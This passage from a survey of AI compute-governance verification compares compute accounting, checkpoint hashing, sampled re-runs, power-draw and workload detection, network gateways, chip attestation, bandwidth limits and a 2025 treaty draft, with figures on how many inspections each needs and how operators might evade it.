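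The declared hours may be inflated too. If a well-run cluster could have finished all the declared jobs in 10% less time, the operator has another 690,000 chip-hours to spare, more than twice the gap in the records. The inspector therefore has to know how fast each job should run, which is hard to judge because utilization varies widely. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to learn how to estimate the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster.

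### Saved checkpoints

The idea of checking training runs from saved records goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who adapted an earlier technique called proof of learning. The design works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) copies the part of the model in its memory and calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores the hash for the inspector.
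2. For each training run, the operator keeps a transcript, which consists of the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of all the parameters at intervals).
3. The inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they re-run parts of the transcript to check that it leads to the parameters in the copy.

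A genuine transcript shows how many operations the run took and what data went into it. The inspector receives only hashes and test results, so the parameters stay secret.

Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector has to examine. A run of 9.9×10^24 operations takes 314 H100s a year at peak speed, which is 0.31% of an owner's 100,000 chips. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the 314 will have saved at least one in any 30 days. Inspecting one chip at random then has a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, so a 90% chance of catching the run requires 771 inspections over the year. The number of inspections hardly changes if the owner uses more chips for a shorter time.

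| Size of the run (operations) | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1×10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9×10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, would be enough to detect a 10^25-operation run anywhere in the world. Shavit assumed ten million fast chips and 1,000 inspections per inspector per year. There are now about twice as many leading AI chips, so the method would need roughly twice as many inspectors.

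The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a copy from the first half of a run doesn't prove that the developer later exceeded the limit. Chips already in use may lack the security hardware that would stop an owner from replacing the firmware. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring because the firmware can't easily distinguish a neural network from a climate model. The proposal is a high-level design, and Shavit presents it as a list of problems for others to solve.

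### Re-running a sample of the work

Re-running everything would take as many chips as the original work, so inspectors have to take samples, and the operator mustn't know in advance which parts they will pick. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, the developer first publishes a code that commits it to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments the checker re-runs. The checker starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the same steps on the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer can delete the segments that weren't selected, which keeps storage manageable.

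In the example, the inspector could divide the 6.9 million declared chip-hours into 69,000 pieces of 100 chip-hours each. By the same formula as for samples of exported chips, a 95% chance of drawing at least one piece that never ran requires:

| Share of declared work that never ran | Chip-hours this frees | Pieces to re-run | Chip-hours for the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 345,000 | 59 | 5,900 |
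| 1% | 69,000 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 2,995 | 299,500 |

To catch a false share of 1%, the inspector would need to run 42 chips all month. Catching a false share of 0.1% would take about 416 chips, or 4% of the number at the site. If only a single piece were false, 299 draws would find it only 0.4% of the time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampling to models' answers, makes the related point that testing each piece more strictly doesn't raise the chance of drawing the false one.

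The formula assumes that the inspector will recognize a false piece when they check it. This is not simple, because even a correct re-run may not match the original bit for bit, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same question, put to the same model 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers, although the model had no random element.

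Karvonen and colleagues found a way around most of this for inference. A language model scores all possible next tokens and normally picks one partly at random. If the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers, over 98% of the tokens match, and where they differ, there are usually only two or three candidates. With this method, 300 tokens were almost always enough to detect that a provider had switched to a cheaper 4-bit version of the model. The inspector can also process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which is often three to five times as fast. The test was weaker for one model when the operator and the inspector used different kinds of chips, because rounding differences hid small changes in the settings.

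Training is harder to replay because small differences carry over from one step to the next. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult to use in optimized training across different types of chips, and methods that make training more reproducible can raise the cost. The inspector therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, which may let a cheater fabricate records that pass. Baker and colleagues list testing for such fabrications as an open problem.

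Cryptographic proofs would avoid the re-run. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

Re-running also needs a cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and guard the chips while the operator controls what leaves the room, ideally little more than "pass" or "fail". Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else.

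### Measuring power

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's electricity use limits how much it can have calculated. An inspector could put a meter on the power supply, where the operator can't tamper with it, and compare the reading with the energy the declared work should have used.

This is difficult because the energy per operation varies a lot. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range on Nvidia's A100 from 0.8 trillionths of a joule for the 8-bit operation that used the least energy to 19.5 for the 32-bit operation that used the most. Among 16-bit operations, the energy varied by a factor of two, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A high reading can therefore mean either that the declared work uses a lot of energy per operation, or that it uses little and undeclared work is running too.

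The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at its peak 16-bit speed. Each row of the table adds a condition to the rows above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work that remains possible |
|---|---|
| The declared work really ran, at 16 bits | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock rate | 0.34 |
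| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use the whole time | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but in tests on a real chip, hidden work equal to 0.41 of its capacity went undetected. Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock rate. Otherwise the figure stays near 1. No method of reading the clock from outside is ready for use.

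Even 0.059, if it held for 10,000 A100s, would leave room for 4.8×10^23 operations in 30 days, about as much as the unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example. It's unclear whether it would hold for a whole site, because the operator can choose how to spread work across chips. The measurements also came from the A100's own energy counter. An external meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which would make the estimate less precise.

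### Telling training from inference

If a rule restricts only training, the inspector may not need to know how much the chips calculated. It could be enough to recognize training when it happens. In 2026, four studies tested this with different measurements:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second.
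- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings per second.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current of a single H200, but continuously for hours.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data center.

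| | Data | Training in the open | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | at least 99.9% of 5-second windows detected | all 188 hidden episodes detected, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
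| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated | at least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | as little as 27% in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

Training leaves traces in power use that inference doesn't. After a chip calculates gradients, it updates the parameters, which mostly means moving data to and from memory. Its arithmetic units do fairly little work during this step, so the current dips briefly. Across a cluster, the chips calculate together and then exchange gradients together, so the site's power rises and falls about once per second. A meter that takes two readings per second can detect this cycle.

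The operator can disturb these patterns, but doing so makes training less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the data center simulation, only extreme variation in the work per step defeated the detector, and in small training experiments this variation required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. A cheater who needs two or three times the chip-hours is also easier to catch with compute accounting, so there is good reason to combine the two methods.

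False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are secretly training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the inspector would catch 99 of them but wrongly flag 303 others, so three in four alarms would be false. Kimpson's single false alarm is not enough to estimate a rate precisely, but at one per 8.8 hours per chip, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. One meter for the whole site would raise far fewer, about three a day at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. The simulated detector did better still when it combined a full day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

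These studies also differ in what the inspector has to trust. Chip readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an operator could replace them with readings from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware when the operator owns the chips, though a cloud company checking its own customers doesn't need it. A probe that measures electrical current avoids the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard it.

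Most detectors learn from examples of training, and they do worse against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson's detector learned only what the permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. This handles unfamiliar disguises better but depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector flagged 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. When the recording contained training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. The test was also easy in some respects, because it used one chip, a model of only 168 million parameters, and an opponent that didn't adapt to the detector.

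### Recording network traffic

A hidden training run is of little use if the model can't leave the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data center and the outside. The gateway hashes all traffic in both directions and gives the inspector only the hashes. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where re-running the declared jobs shows whether they produced it. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records.

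The gateway also rewrites unused fields in message headers and evens out the timing of messages, since an operator could hide information in either. Passive optical splitters send the same light signal to both sides, so neither has to trust the other's processor. The remaining leaks must be very small, because even one megabit per second is enough to leak a 140-gigabyte model in 13 days.

This proposal is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The proposal also relies on guards or cameras to make sure nobody adds a cable. Taps inside the cluster could record the gradients themselves, but Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need a way to verify from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

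### Reports from the chip itself

The most direct evidence would come from the chip. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only system software signed by an approved party. That software could issue a signed certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The inspector could use it to test a model while the model stays secret.

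Several chipmakers, including Nvidia, already offer versions of Confidential Computing, and a limited form of the certificates exists as open-source software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a government with physical access to them. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Some flaws are in the silicon, where no update can fix them. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. There are now several times that many AI chips in the world.

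### Limiting bandwidth

An inspector could also make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart consider a limit on bandwidth especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The inspector needs access to the building and control over the network equipment, but doesn't need to see any code.

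Eight such sets would contain 1,024 H100s in total. Suppose each set had an outside link of 1 gigabit per second, and they trained a 70-billion-parameter model together in the usual way. In each step, each set would calculate for about 4 seconds and then take 33 minutes to send 245 gigabytes of gradients, so the chips would be idle 99.8% of the time.

Serving users takes much less bandwidth. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens per second, a set of 128 chips generates 128,000. Chat services add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, according to Cankaya and colleagues, so the set sends about 0.2 gigabits per second, a fifth of the limit.

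Legitimate users would still notice the limit:

- Loading a new model with a trillion 8-bit parameters into a set would take more than two hours.
- Services that handle video or very large files could exceed the limit.
- Scientists couldn't run large simulations across several sets.
- A developer with permission to train a large model would need a separate site without the limit.

Low-communication training weakens the barrier considerably. Participants in the Covenant-72B run each sent about 13 megabits per second on average, a sixteenth of the chat traffic in this example, so a limit that allows ordinary chat would also allow that training. Without the packaging, the chat answers would need only about 3 megabits per second, and a limit at that level would stop a run like Covenant-72B. But loading the trillion-parameter model under that limit would take a month unless inspectors supervised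 a faster transfer. Developers could also respond to the limit by exchanging less data or exchanging it less often.

A set can also train a model without any outside link. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s do 10^24 operations in about 228 days and 10^25 in a little over six years. The barrier therefore works best against very large runs, and the sets have to get smaller as chips get faster.

### Two surveys of the options

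Baker and colleagues sort the methods by technology into six layers: reports from chips, network taps, physical sensors combined with re-running, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is supposed to cover all four checks on its own, so that a cheater has to get past several at once. If three independent layers each missed 20% of violations, together they would miss 0.8%.

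The layers aren't as independent as this calculation assumes. Network taps and physical sensors may both depend on a trusted cluster to analyze their data, and a flaw in that cluster could defeat both. Whistleblowers and interviews both depend on staff who know about the violation and are willing to talk. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely" independent and expect that violators could get around the technical ones until research has advanced considerably.

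Scher and Thiergart start from what a treaty might require, such as proof that nobody is training a large model, and ask which methods could provide it. They put more weight on access, since inspectors who can walk through a data center need less technology. They are also less hopeful about recognizing training from measurements such as power use, because they consider it difficult against a determined government. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, though they used single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data.

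Both surveys think verification is feasible with enough effort. The estimates of time and cost that they and Cankaya and colleagues give cover only parts of a system:

| Method | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Inspections and security cameras | could start immediately with access to the sites |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | little preparation |
| Network gateway | a small team for a few months, for a demonstration |
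| Security processor added to existing chips | less than two years to design and test |
| Replacement of chips with weak security | $120 billion for four million H100s |
| Most other technical methods | years of research |

The security processor would sit beside an AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job or control which other chips it exchanges data with. The two-year estimate dates from 2024 and covers design and testing. Installation on millions of chips would come afterward.

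### A treaty draft from 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would depend on these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organization that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

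- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors have continuous physical access to monitored chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.
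- Countries restrict research into more efficient AI methods, because such methods would make models trained below the limit more capable.

The limit of 10^24 operations is low; DeepSeek's R1 took four times as many. It is also hard to enforce through accounting alone, because reaching it takes only about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. That is 0.8% of a year's chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s, and 0.08% at one with 100,000. The site in the earlier example, with 300,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, could pass the limit in ten weeks.

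Monitoring under the draft therefore starts by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones (inference). This is easier at a site permitted only to run inference, because any sign of training is a reason to investigate and the inspector doesn't have to account for every hour of chip use.

The draft relies on keeping groups of chips small when they are outside monitored facilities. A group of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to perform 10^22, the point at which approval is required. If a hundred such groups trained together over the internet without losing efficiency, they could reach 10^24 in 18 days. Each group would have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model and its working data. Inspectors would have to detect this cooperation through internet traffic, informants or purchase records,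 since no single group would exceed the limit on chips.
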